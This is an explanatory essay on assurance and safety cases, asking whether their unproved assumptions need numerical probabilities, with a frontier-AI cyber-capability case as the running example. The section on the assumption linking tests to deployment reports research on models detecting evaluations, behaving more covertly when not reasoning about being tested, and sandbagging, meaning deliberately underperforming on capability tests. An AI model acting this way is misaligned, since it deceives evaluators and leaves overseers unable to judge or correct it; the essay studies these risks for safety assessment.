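# Whether the assumptions in an assurance case need numerical probabilities

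## Assurance cases, their unproved assumptions, and the meaning of confidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system has a stated property, such as reliability or security. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. A developer typically writes one before a major decision, such as whether to deploy the system. A reviewer then examines it before it goes to the decision-maker, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The developer has to argue from the evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use, so a list of good practices would not qualify.

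The method developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Assurance there had meant following fixed design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that this made developers examine the safety of their own systems. In 1997 the British Ministry of Defence issued the first standard that explicitly required a safety case for software, according to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history of the field from the viewpoint of the assurance firm Adelard. More recently the idea has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases now appear in the safety policies of leading developers and in international research agendas. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical research on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

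Every assurance case rests on some claims that its evidence does not prove. Specialists disagree about how a developer should express confidence in those claims, particularly whether each needs a numerical probability.

### The parts of a case

Suppose a developer wants to deploy an AI system that can write and run code. Before release, testers give it a series of cyber-attack tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and it fails them. The developer concludes that deploying the system adds no serious cyber risk. This example follows a template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) for an "inability argument", meaning an argument that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards.

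| Part | Meaning | In the cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The conclusion of the case | Deploying the system adds no serious cyber risk |
| Subclaim | A claim that supports a higher claim | The system cannot help an unskilled attacker break into critical infrastructure |
| Evidence | A record of something observed | Logs and scores from the attack tasks |
| Sideclaim | A stated condition under which one step of the argument is sound | The tasks and test conditions are representative of real attacks |
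| Assumption | A claim that the argument uses without evidence of its own | The testers have thought of every important way to miss an ability |
| Defeater | A specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference | The testers gave the system no web browser, but users will |

The template relies mainly on two kinds of step. In a decomposition, the developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and adds a sideclaim that the list is complete. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim that nobody can check directly ("the system is poor at finding software flaws") with one that testers can check ("the system fails this set of tasks"). The sideclaim here is that the second claim is a fair stand-in for the first.

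A sideclaim is an assumption when the developer gives no evidence for it. Goemans and colleagues openly make three such assumptions. One is true by definition, since every cyberattack is either conventional or novel. The other two could be false: that the developer has identified every relevant aspect of the tasks, and that weak effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the system are the only important ways to miss an ability.

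The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as providing a "convincing and sound argument". An argument is sound only if its conclusion follows from its premises and all the premises are true, so under this definition one false assumption makes the whole case unsound, even if the test records are careful.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses three types of defeater taken from earlier work. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as when an outside researcher uses the AI system to break into a real network. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, as when a bug in the scoring software has recorded successes as failures. An undercutting defeater challenges the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, the scores may be accurate but a poor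 guide to what real attackers could do, because the attackers will have better tools.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a framework in which a developer must search for defeaters and deal with each one. The developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the argument. If neither is possible and the remaining risk is small, the developer may knowingly accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

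### The assumption that links tests to deployment

The cyber example depends mainly on the evaluation-to-deployment assumption that what testers observed about the AI system's behaviour also holds in real use. This assumption has three parts, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

For the assurance case to hold, the testers must have brought out the system's full ability. Results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, supporting software and extra training that testers use to get a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than the version of the model did. Attackers may also have resources that testers lack. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state that could use its private database of software flaws to train the system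 on better material than the developer has.

The tasks must also cover the uses that matter. The template relies on Capture-the-Flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. These are easy to grade, but success in a practice environment is not the same as success against a power company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that such tests may leave out the tools, users, permissions, incentives and combinations of components that shape behaviour elsewhere. It adds that these gaps create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous ability exists.

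The system must also behave in tests as it does in use. When asked, frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of deployment with accuracy well above chance, according to research summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which covert behaviour became more frequent when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less frequent when they inserted such reasoning. So a test can make a model look better behaved than it is. How much better is unclear, because the same kind of intervention had small effects at most on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to other work cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

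Those experiments concern conduct. In the cyber example, which concerns skill, the matching worry is sandbagging, when a system deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues treated it as a failure of elicitation and thought in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. But *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites research showing that models can strategically underperform in the evaluations meant to measure them.

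More testing reduces some of these doubts, but it cannot remove the assumption. A system that completes an attack has the ability, but when a system fails, testers learn only that the ability did not appear under those conditions. They can try harder tasks or supply better tools, and the developer will need the same assumption for the new results. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that a system with an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so behavioural tests give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound unless the system cooperates. A developer who argues from such tests alone therefore has to assume cooperation.

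That result concerns what tests can show in principle. On current practice, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that today's tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about high-stakes deployments, based on experience in other safety-critical industries. Monitoring after release would provide more direct evidence, but a developer can add it to the case only after the decision to deploy.

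### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty in an assurance case is separate from doubt about the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby use a coin to distinguish uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads varies by chance, however well they know the coin. This is uncertainty in the world, or aleatoric uncertainty. If they don't know whether the coin is fair, they also face uncertainty about the world, or epistemic uncertainty.

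In an assurance case, epistemic uncertainty takes the form of doubt about the argument. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, this doubt can concern the inference from supporting claims to a higher claim, the scope and relevance of the context, or the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence.

The cyber example has both kinds of uncertainty. An AI system may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, and that variation is aleatoric. Testers can repeat the task until they have a good estimate of how often the system succeeds, but they cannot learn this way whether the task resembles an attack that someone would attempt. That doubt about the evaluation-to-deployment assumption is epistemic. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, think much of the uncertainty about software safety is epistemic, so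 they expect expert judgement to stay important.

### A probability inside a claim, and confidence in the claim

Some claims contain a probability, such as "this component fails less than once in 10,000 uses." Such a claim is either true or false, and an engineer can be more or less sure that it is true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the probability in the claim an internal probabilistic assessment and the engineer's confidence in the claim an external one. Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast as a comparison. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and past forecasts of sun have been right 95% of the time, the 95% measures trust in the forecaster and is not part of the prediction about the weather.

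The two figures can differ a great deal in their effect on risk. Take an engineer who is 90% sure that the component fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the claim is true, the chance of failure on the next use is below 0.0001. If it is false, the engineer has no guarantee, and in the worst case the component fails every time. The overall chance of failure could then be almost as high as

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1.

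Few real components are that bad, and some testing would expose one that was. But nearly all of this upper limit comes from the engineer's doubt about the claim rather than the failure rate it states. Claims based on software testing can also leave out this kind of doubt. Researchers in the early 1990s investigated how strong a claim testing could justify, and *Safety and Assurance Cases* mentions a practical limit of one in 10,000. That limit made no allowance for doubt about the assumptions behind the tests.

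The top claim in the cyber example contains no probability. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI. They also wrote their claims as simply true or false, and named this as a limitation. In reality, developers would hold the claims with varying confidence, which probabilities might express better. The international ISO/IEC/IEEE standard allows the uncertainties in a case to be numerical or non-numerical.

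The word "confidence" is ambiguous. For Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence in a claim is a person's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues also start with degree of belief in the claim, but then describe it as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. These probabilities can differ. For example, an AI system might be harmless even though its testers did a poor job, so the claim that it is harmless would be true but the argument for it would be bad. The harm from deployment depends on whether the claim is true, but a reviewer usually has only the argument to go on.

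### Credence and acceptance

Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Acceptance means treating a claim as true for the purpose of an argument, whatever one's credence in it. A safety engineer might think it only fairly likely that the attack tasks are representative, but accept that they are so that the review can proceed.

Acceptance is all or nothing and can be chosen, whereas credence comes in degrees and people cannot simply decide to have more of it. Anyone who accepts every premise of a valid argument has to accept the conclusion, but a person can be fairly sure of each of 20 assumptions and still expect at least one of them to be false. Some philosophers doubt that acceptance is a basic attitude. Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, argues that one well-known version of it reduces to a combination of simpler elements.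 The word is still useful for assurance, where people often have to proceed on claims they are unsure of.

For the cyber case to reach its conclusion, the developer has to accept the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. The dispute is about what the developer should state about confidence in it, and there are four main answers:

- Give the assumption a probability, and use it with the probabilities of the other claims to calculate confidence in the top claim.
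- Give reasons for accepting the assumption, answer the serious objections to it, and attach no number.
- Report a Baconian probability, "x out of y", where y is the number of defeaters that reviewers have identified and x the number they have eliminated.
- Use Dempster-Shafer theory to give a lower and an upper measure of support, called belief and plausibility, and leave the gap between them uncommitted.

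## The case for giving every assumption a probability

Bayesians think a developer should attach a probability to every assumption in an assurance case. The probability is a degree of belief, so it need not come from counting past events. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) define confidence in a claim as one person's judgement of the probability that it is true. That person might be the regulator who decides whether the system is acceptable. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, assessors or subject specialists record such a probability for each assumption, but only after the argument has passed a separate check of its logic.

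British engineers faced the problem that Bayesians want to solve when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure strongly enough. A review of the wider safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker figure.

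Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that nobody could clearly say how confident the assessor was in either figure, how confident the regulator needed to be, or what should happen to the doubt that remained. Later tests supported the figure of 1 in 1,000, so the judgement seems to have been good. But without a number for confidence, nobody could say how much doubt the regulators had accepted.

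### Why a decision needs the number

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, explains the decision argument with a frozen lake. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, which is a credence of 80% that it will hold. If an afternoon's skating is worth 1 and a soaking costs 1, the expected value of trying the ice is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

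Staying ashore is worth 0, so the skater should go. If falling in were worth −10 instead of −1, the sum would be 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the skater should stay ashore, even though their belief about the ice hasn't changed.

A deployment decision has the same form. Let p be the developer's credence in the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a release brings a benefit B if the assumption is true and a loss L if it is false. The release has a positive expected value only if

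p × B > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (B + L).

If the loss L would be 99 times the benefit B, p has to be above 99%. A developer without a figure for p cannot complete this calculation, however carefully they have estimated B and L.

So anyone who chooses by expected value needs some figure for the doubt, but it need not be precise. In this example the developer only needs to know whether p is above or below 99%, so a rough judgement such as "certainly below 95%" would be enough. The argument also cannot show that the developer's figure is good.

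The argument also has no force against someone who chooses in another way. For cases in which nobody knows the probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey replied that, as Wald himself had proved, the minimax choice is under weak conditions the one a Bayesian would make starting from the least favourable probabilities. Someone who follows the rule therefore acts like a very pessimistic Bayesian. Jeffrey thought this too cautious as a general policy, because it treats nature as if it were an opponent who wants us to lose. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes right, and that he had no account of when.

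Numbers also help people understand one another. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people involved in the planning interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. But a number makes a belief easier to communicate whether or not the belief is well founded. As a warning, Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the Challenger disaster. Engineers had serious worries about how seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

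### What a Dutch book shows

According to the coherence argument, people whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, he mentioned the point only in passing, and philosophers still dispute what he meant to show.

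Suppose a reviewer has a credence of 0.51 that the attack tasks are representative and a credence of 0.51 that they are not. The reviewer regards 51 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the tasks are representative, and for a bet that pays $1 if they are not. If the reviewer buys both bets for $1.02, exactly one will pay $1, so the reviewer loses 2 cents in every case. The figures come from an illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

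The same thing can happen with the assumptions in a case. Imagine a reviewer who is 90% sure that the tasks are representative, but 95% sure that the tasks are representative and the scoring software works. This is incoherent, because both claims cannot be more likely to be true than one of them alone. The reviewer would sell a bet that pays $1 on the first claim for 90 cents and buy one that pays $1 on the combined claim for 95 cents, losing 5 cents at the outset. The reviewer cannot recover that loss, because whenever the second bet pays $1, the reviewer owes $1 on the first.

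Skyrms lists the laws a person must obey to be safe from such bets. No probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. He calls the mathematics trivial and well understood, but says its significance for the theory of knowledge remains controversial. Christensen (2001) gives one reason in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*. The argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences, such as a willingness to bet, and a fault in someone's preferences is not obviously a fault in their beliefs.

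Coherence does not make a credence accurate. A reviewer who is 99% sure that the tasks are representative and 1% sure that they are not is safe from a Dutch book, and so is a reviewer with those figures reversed. The Dutch book argument also does not oblige anyone to have a number, since a person who declines to bet loses nothing. But it gives people who do state credences a good reason to combine them by the laws of probability, which matters when a case has more than one assumption.

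### Rudner and Jeffrey on acceptance

Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s over whether an expert should accept claims at all. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. His argument is now called the argument from inductive risk, a phrase that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, traces to Hempel.

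Jeffrey agreed that whether to accept a hypothesis depends on the stakes, but he concluded that scientists should report its probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a test gives some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. This may be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the doctor gets bad advice, and if the scientist rejects it, the vet does. If the scientist instead gives both of them the same probability, each can use it to make their own decision.

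Rudner had already considered this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. A scientist can have a degree of belief without first accepting a claim about it. That seems right, but someone who writes "90%" in an official report still has to decide how much work to put into the figure, and should do more when lives depend on it. Jeffrey himself counted Rudner's reply among the most serious difficulties for his view. Another was that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

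Unlike a scientific law, an assurance case usually supports one decision about one use of a system. Jeffrey allowed that the scientist could make a separate judgement for each decision, and reviewers do this when they accept an assumption for a single deployment. His argument has more force when several decisions depend on the same assumption. For example, a developer might assume that testers have brought out an AI system's full ability, and rely on this first for a release to a few security firms and later for a release to the public. The second group of reviewers can judge whether the assumption is certain enough for their decision if the first review recorded a credence, such as 95%, but not if it recorded only that the assumption was acceptable.

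### Assumptions that count as certain

Bayesians also object that if an assumption is accepted without a probability, any calculation that relies on it gives the same result as if its probability were 1.

Bishop and colleagues describe a software system that has handled 4,602 test demands without failing. A standard calculation gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The calculation assumes that the test demands have the same mix as demands in real use, which is the engineers' counterpart of the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. It also assumes a perfect test oracle, meaning that whatever judges the tests recognises every failure.

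Suppose an assessor has seen the results and is 90% sure that both of these assumptions hold. The 99% applies only if they do. Confidence in the claim is therefore at least

0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89,

plus whatever confidence the assessor would have if an assumption were false. That extra amount could be anything from 0 to 0.1, and the tests do not help to determine it. To report 99% is to replace the 0.9 with 1. Bishop and colleagues agree that doubt about assumptions should lower the assessor's confidence, but they say it is generally harder to quantify than the effect of more testing, and likely to need expert judgement.

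Doubt about an assumption can disappear from the conclusion even when someone calculates nothing and so never assigns the assumption a probability of 1. Barrett and colleagues observe that the top claims of AI safety cases are often simple statements that a deployment does not pose unacceptable risk, even though developers often cannot be certain of this. Unless such a case reports its doubts separately, a decision-maker who reads the top claim cannot tell whether that claim depends on one slightly doubtful assumption or on twenty.

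### How small doubts add up

The preface paradox concerns the difference between relying on one assumption and relying on twenty. An author has checked every statement in a long book and believes each of them. The author also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, and so believes, and says in the preface, that this one does too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

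The paradox is a problem for acceptance, because someone who accepts every statement in the book has to accept that the book contains no mistakes. It isn't a problem for credences, because someone can have high credence in each statement and low credence that they are all true.

If an assurance case has 20 independent assumptions, each with a probability of 95%, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If nobody knows how the assumptions depend on one another, the only safe method is to add up the doubts. Twenty doubts of 5% come to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum probability that all of them are true is 0.

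| How the 20 assumptions are related | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| They are all true or all false together | 95% |
| They are independent | About 36% |
| Exactly one is false in every possible situation | 0% |

The last row is consistent with everything the assessor has said, though it sounds contrived. It would hold if there were 20 equally likely situations, with a different one of the 20 assumptions false in each. Each assumption would then be true in 19 of the 20 situations, or 95%, but they would never all be true at once.

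To be 95% sure that all 20 assumptions are true, the assessor would need to be about 99.74% sure of each if they are independent, and 99.75% sure if the assessor doesn't know how they depend on each other. So dependence hardly matters once the doubts are very small. But the assessor must be able to distinguish 95% confidence from 99.75%, and whether people can do this is a separate question.

These figures are not the probability that the system is safe, since a safe system can have a flawed safety case. If the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true together, and can be more probable. Bloomfield and Rushby used to combine confidence by multiplying probabilities or adding doubts. They no longer recommend either method for general use, partly because the resulting confidence in the top claim was always very low. The preface paradox gives a strong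 reason to keep track of small doubts, but it doesn't show how to combine them.

### When doubts depend on each other

Littlewood and Wright studied dependence between assumptions in a two-legged argument, in which two separate lines of evidence support one claim. The claim was that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg was a long series of tests without a failure, which relied on the assumption that the test oracle was correct. The other was a formal verification that the system met its specification, which relied on the assumption that the specification was correct. These assumptions are likely to be linked, because people who misunderstand what a system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

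They represented the argument as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on others. Even this simplified model needed 12 numbers to describe an expert's beliefs when both legs had succeeded. With one set of beliefs, either leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. The second leg helped, but less than it would have if the legs had been independent, in which case the remaining doubt would have been 1.4% (12% × 12%).

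Another of their examples shows how much the link can matter. An expert is 80% sure that the specification is correct, the verification method is infallible if the specification is correct, and the system has passed 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt about the claim depends on whether the expert thinks the oracle would still be correct if the specification were wrong. If so, the doubt is 0.022%. If not, it is 9.8%, more than 400 times as large. The expert therefore has to say how the assumptions are related, as well as giving each one a probability.

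The model also produced cases in which good results lowered confidence. In one, an expert began 99.6% sure of the claim but was only 67% sure after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert's initial beliefs implied about one failure in every 2,500 demands, or about seven in the tests. Finding none made it much more plausible that the oracle was missing failures. The probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%, and because the expert thought a faulty oracle usually went with a faulty specification, confidence in the system fell too. Similarly, if an AI system failed every cyber-attack task, including easy ones that weaker systems had solved, testers might suspect sandbagging or a bug in the scoring.

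Littlewood and Wright doubted that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in these examples. They had also made pessimistic simplifications, such as assuming that a faulty oracle never reports a failure, and these may have strengthened the effect. They concluded that the Bayesian approach was the right way to represent uncertainty, but warned against trusting the output of such a network without understanding how it arises.

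A more important gap for this question is that their model treats the tests as perfectly representative of real use, a simplification they called unrealistic. Even this careful Bayesian analysis therefore treats the assumption that links tests to deployment as certain. To treat it as uncertain, they would have needed another variable with its own probability and links to the others.

### What 99% confidence guarantees

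Bishop and colleagues asked what one can conclude from a single statement of confidence. They had seen engineers reason informally that 99% confidence that a component failed less than once in 100,000 demands let them safely treat it as certain that it failed less than once in 1,000. This looks cautious because the second claim is 100 times weaker.

To test the reasoning, let y be the claimed failure probability and x the expert's doubt about the claim. The expert believes with probability 1 − x that the true failure probability is no more than y, and says nothing else. The worst case has the same form as for the engineer who was 90% sure of a component: the failure probability is y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

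(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, this is 0.0100099, or about 1 in 100. The engineers' supposedly cautious figure of 1 in 1,000 was ten times too low to serve as a guarantee.

The formula treats x and y the same way, so the larger one mostly determines the result. In practice, this is usually the doubt. If the engineers changed their claim to one failure in a billion demands and remained 99% confident, the guarantee would still be about 1 in 100. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, an expert could claim 1 in 10,000 but would need to be 99.91% confident of it.

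Bishop and colleagues thought this bound too pessimistic to be useful by itself, because it allows for a component that always fails, which a single successful demand rules out. They therefore recalculated the worst case for an expert who has also seen the system operate without failure. If the expert was 99% confident at the start that the failure probability was below 0.0005, the bound is about 0.0105 before any operation. After 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.00057, close to the original claim. For the claim of 1 in 100,000, the same formula gives a bound of about 1.4 in 100,000 after 1,000 demands without a failure.

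This large improvement requires the demands to be representative of real use and the oracle to be perfect. If the expert's 1% doubt is that the component has a fault that representative tests would reveal, tests will soon reduce it. If the doubt is that the tests do not resemble real use, more tests of the same kind will leave it about where it was, and the guarantee will stay near 1 in 100. An AI developer's doubt about the evaluation-to-deployment assumption is often of the second kind.

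### Where the starting probabilities come from

A common objection is that the priors, the probabilities a person starts with, are arbitrary. Bayes' theorem specifies how to update credences on new evidence, but two experts who start with different priors can see the same evidence and still disagree. Jeffrey acknowledged that the most influential school of statistics in his day thought that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified.

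One Bayesian reply is to admit that the numbers are subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby describe their confidence figures as subjective judgements, preferably reached by consensus among assessors. Writing a prior down lets colleagues challenge it, when it would otherwise influence the decision unexamined. This is a good reason to write priors down, but it does not show that any particular prior is reasonable.

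Bayesians also point out that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. In the calculation by Bishop and colleagues, the guarantee approaches the claimed figure y after enough demands without failure, whatever doubt the expert started with (short of complete disbelief). But this requires a long run of relevant evidence, and nobody can run thousands of independent trials to check whether one particular set of tests represents one particular deployment.

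Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of the same work, tries to avoid arbitrary choices. An expert states only the beliefs they can justify, such as their level of confidence in a single claim. The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, updates each on the evidence, and reports the least favourable result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the aim as capturing all of the expert's beliefs and nothing more, so that the analyst does not add optimism the expert never expressed. It extends the approach to doubt about the statistical model itself, including the usual assumption that test results are independent.

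The method is a form of robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how much a result changes when its inputs change, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. If the expert can justify more detailed beliefs, fewer priors remain to consider. The conservative answer then approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). This partly answers Jeffrey's complaint about minimax, since the analyst is pessimistic only about matters that the expert's stated beliefs leave open.

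*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how much a justified prior can reduce the testing a system needs. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take around 115,000 years. But if the assessor begins 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same number of hours without failure supports a prediction of about ten times as many. Regulators can also begin with confidence in the first few aircraft for the first few months, then use the record of those flights to justify more. With both steps, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

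The method can be misused because the least favourable prior depends on the question, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows for autonomous vehicles. An analyst who finds the worst prior for the expected chance of a fatality per mile cannot reuse it for another measure of reliability. Doing so makes the result too optimistic, even though everyone believes the calculation is cautious.

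Conservative Bayesian inference still requires an expert to supply one or two probabilities, though not a complete set. In the aircraft example, both steps rely on the initial 95%, which the engineers have to justify by other means. For the evaluation-to-deployment assumption, a developer would likewise have to state at least how much doubt remains that the tests represent real use. Bishop and colleagues, who favour the approach, report that even one or two such figures are hard to get from experts.

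## The case for judging assumptions by argument, without numbers

Other specialists think reviewers should judge an assumption by the reasons for it, without giving it a probability. The developer writes down why the assumption is reasonable, other people look for mistakes in those reasons, and the reviewer decides whether to accept the assumption for a particular use of the system. The outcome is a yes or no with a written justification.

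### What a number leaves out

Suppose two developers each report 90% confidence that their attack tasks represent real attacks. One compared the results of similar tests with what happened after 50 earlier releases, while the other chose a figure that felt about right. A decision-maker who sees only the figures cannot tell which deserves more trust.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) argue in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* that somebody has to choose the inputs to every method that calculates confidence, so a reviewer still has to judge how much knowledge lay behind each choice. That judgement is qualitative, and it is lost when a calculation combines the inputs. They show how to turn their own method into a probability formula, with 0.5 standing for complete ignorance, but advise against using it because they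 worry that probabilities suggest more precision than the knowledge can support.

A Bayesian can reply that developers should report their reasons along with the number, and give a range if a single figure looks too precise. This answers most of the objection, but in practice the decision-maker may still receive the figure without the reasons.

Hafver and colleagues prefer a method in which a reviewer marks a claim as true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise marks it as uncertain. Knowledge is strong if the evidence is consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method behind it is sound. When the knowledge is weak, the reviewer may still accept the claim as an assumption, but only if somebody can either enforce it or notice when it stops being true and respond.

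Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The developer wants to claim that the tool does as well as a human expert who inspects the structure close up. The tool has matched experts on a set of test images, and the knowledge behind that result is strong. But experts might find more cracks on site than they do in photographs. Nobody has answered this doubt, so the top claim is uncertain. The case also assumes that the photographs cover at least as much of the structure as a physical inspection would. The reviewers accept this assumption because they can check and control the coverage.

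The same test separates different parts of the evaluation-to-deployment assumption. A developer who assumes that users will have no web browser can enforce this by not providing one. But the developer cannot enforce the assumption that testers have brought out the system's full ability, and might discover that it was false only after an attack. The method is coarse, since a slight doubt and a serious one can both leave the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues think no argument with an uncertain part should pass. They have not yet tried the method on real cases.

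### What practitioners think of the numbers

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, in industries such as cars, defence and rail. They had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. The researchers asked them about quantitative methods, which assign numbers to the parts of an argument and use them to calculate confidence in its top claim.

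| Experience of quantitative methods | Unfavourable | Favourable | Unclear or no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used one on a real system | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Knew of them but had not used one on a real system | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Did not know of them | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Experience unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 1 | 5 |

The critics doubted that the methods gave trustworthy results. Some thought a baseless number was worse than none, because people outside the field might trust it instead of looking for better evidence. Others thought an assurance case contained too much detail to reduce to a few figures. One imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident that a system would not hurt anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Participants also doubted that experts could reliably supply the inputs, which can be numerous. One published method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom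 of the argument and three for each claim above, and a large industrial case can have about 500 parts.

The only participant with a favourable opinion had found that experts could respond usefully to a starting probability, even an arbitrary one. They found it easier to say how it should change than to produce a figure from scratch.

These results are better evidence of what practitioners distrust than of any failure in the methods. None of the participants recorded as unfavourable had clearly used one of the methods on a real system. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and they warn that the sample is too small to support statistical conclusions about practitioners in general. No participant listed frontier AI among their industries. The questions were also about calculating confidence for a whole argument, and a practitioner could reject that but still be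 willing to give a probability for one important assumption.

Participants also criticized qualitative methods. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent experts, but one thought the profession relied on it too much. Nine described a problem that Diemert and colleagues call "confidence in confidence", the difficulty of knowing whether an assessment of confidence is itself reliable. Participants raised this problem about numbers and also about searches for defeaters, where nobody knows when to stop looking.

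### Reasons that other people can check

A written reason gives a critic something to challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American bombers in the Second World War. The air force examined damaged aircraft that had returned and found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Concluding that the fuselage needed more armour meant inferring survival from damage, but all the data came from aircraft that had survived. Aircraft hit in the engines had often not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had no holes.

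Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In the cyber example, the measured claim is that the system failed the tasks, and the useful claim is that it cannot help real attackers. Writing down both claims exposes the assumption that links them. A Bayesian model could have handled the missing bombers correctly, but only after somebody noticed they were missing.

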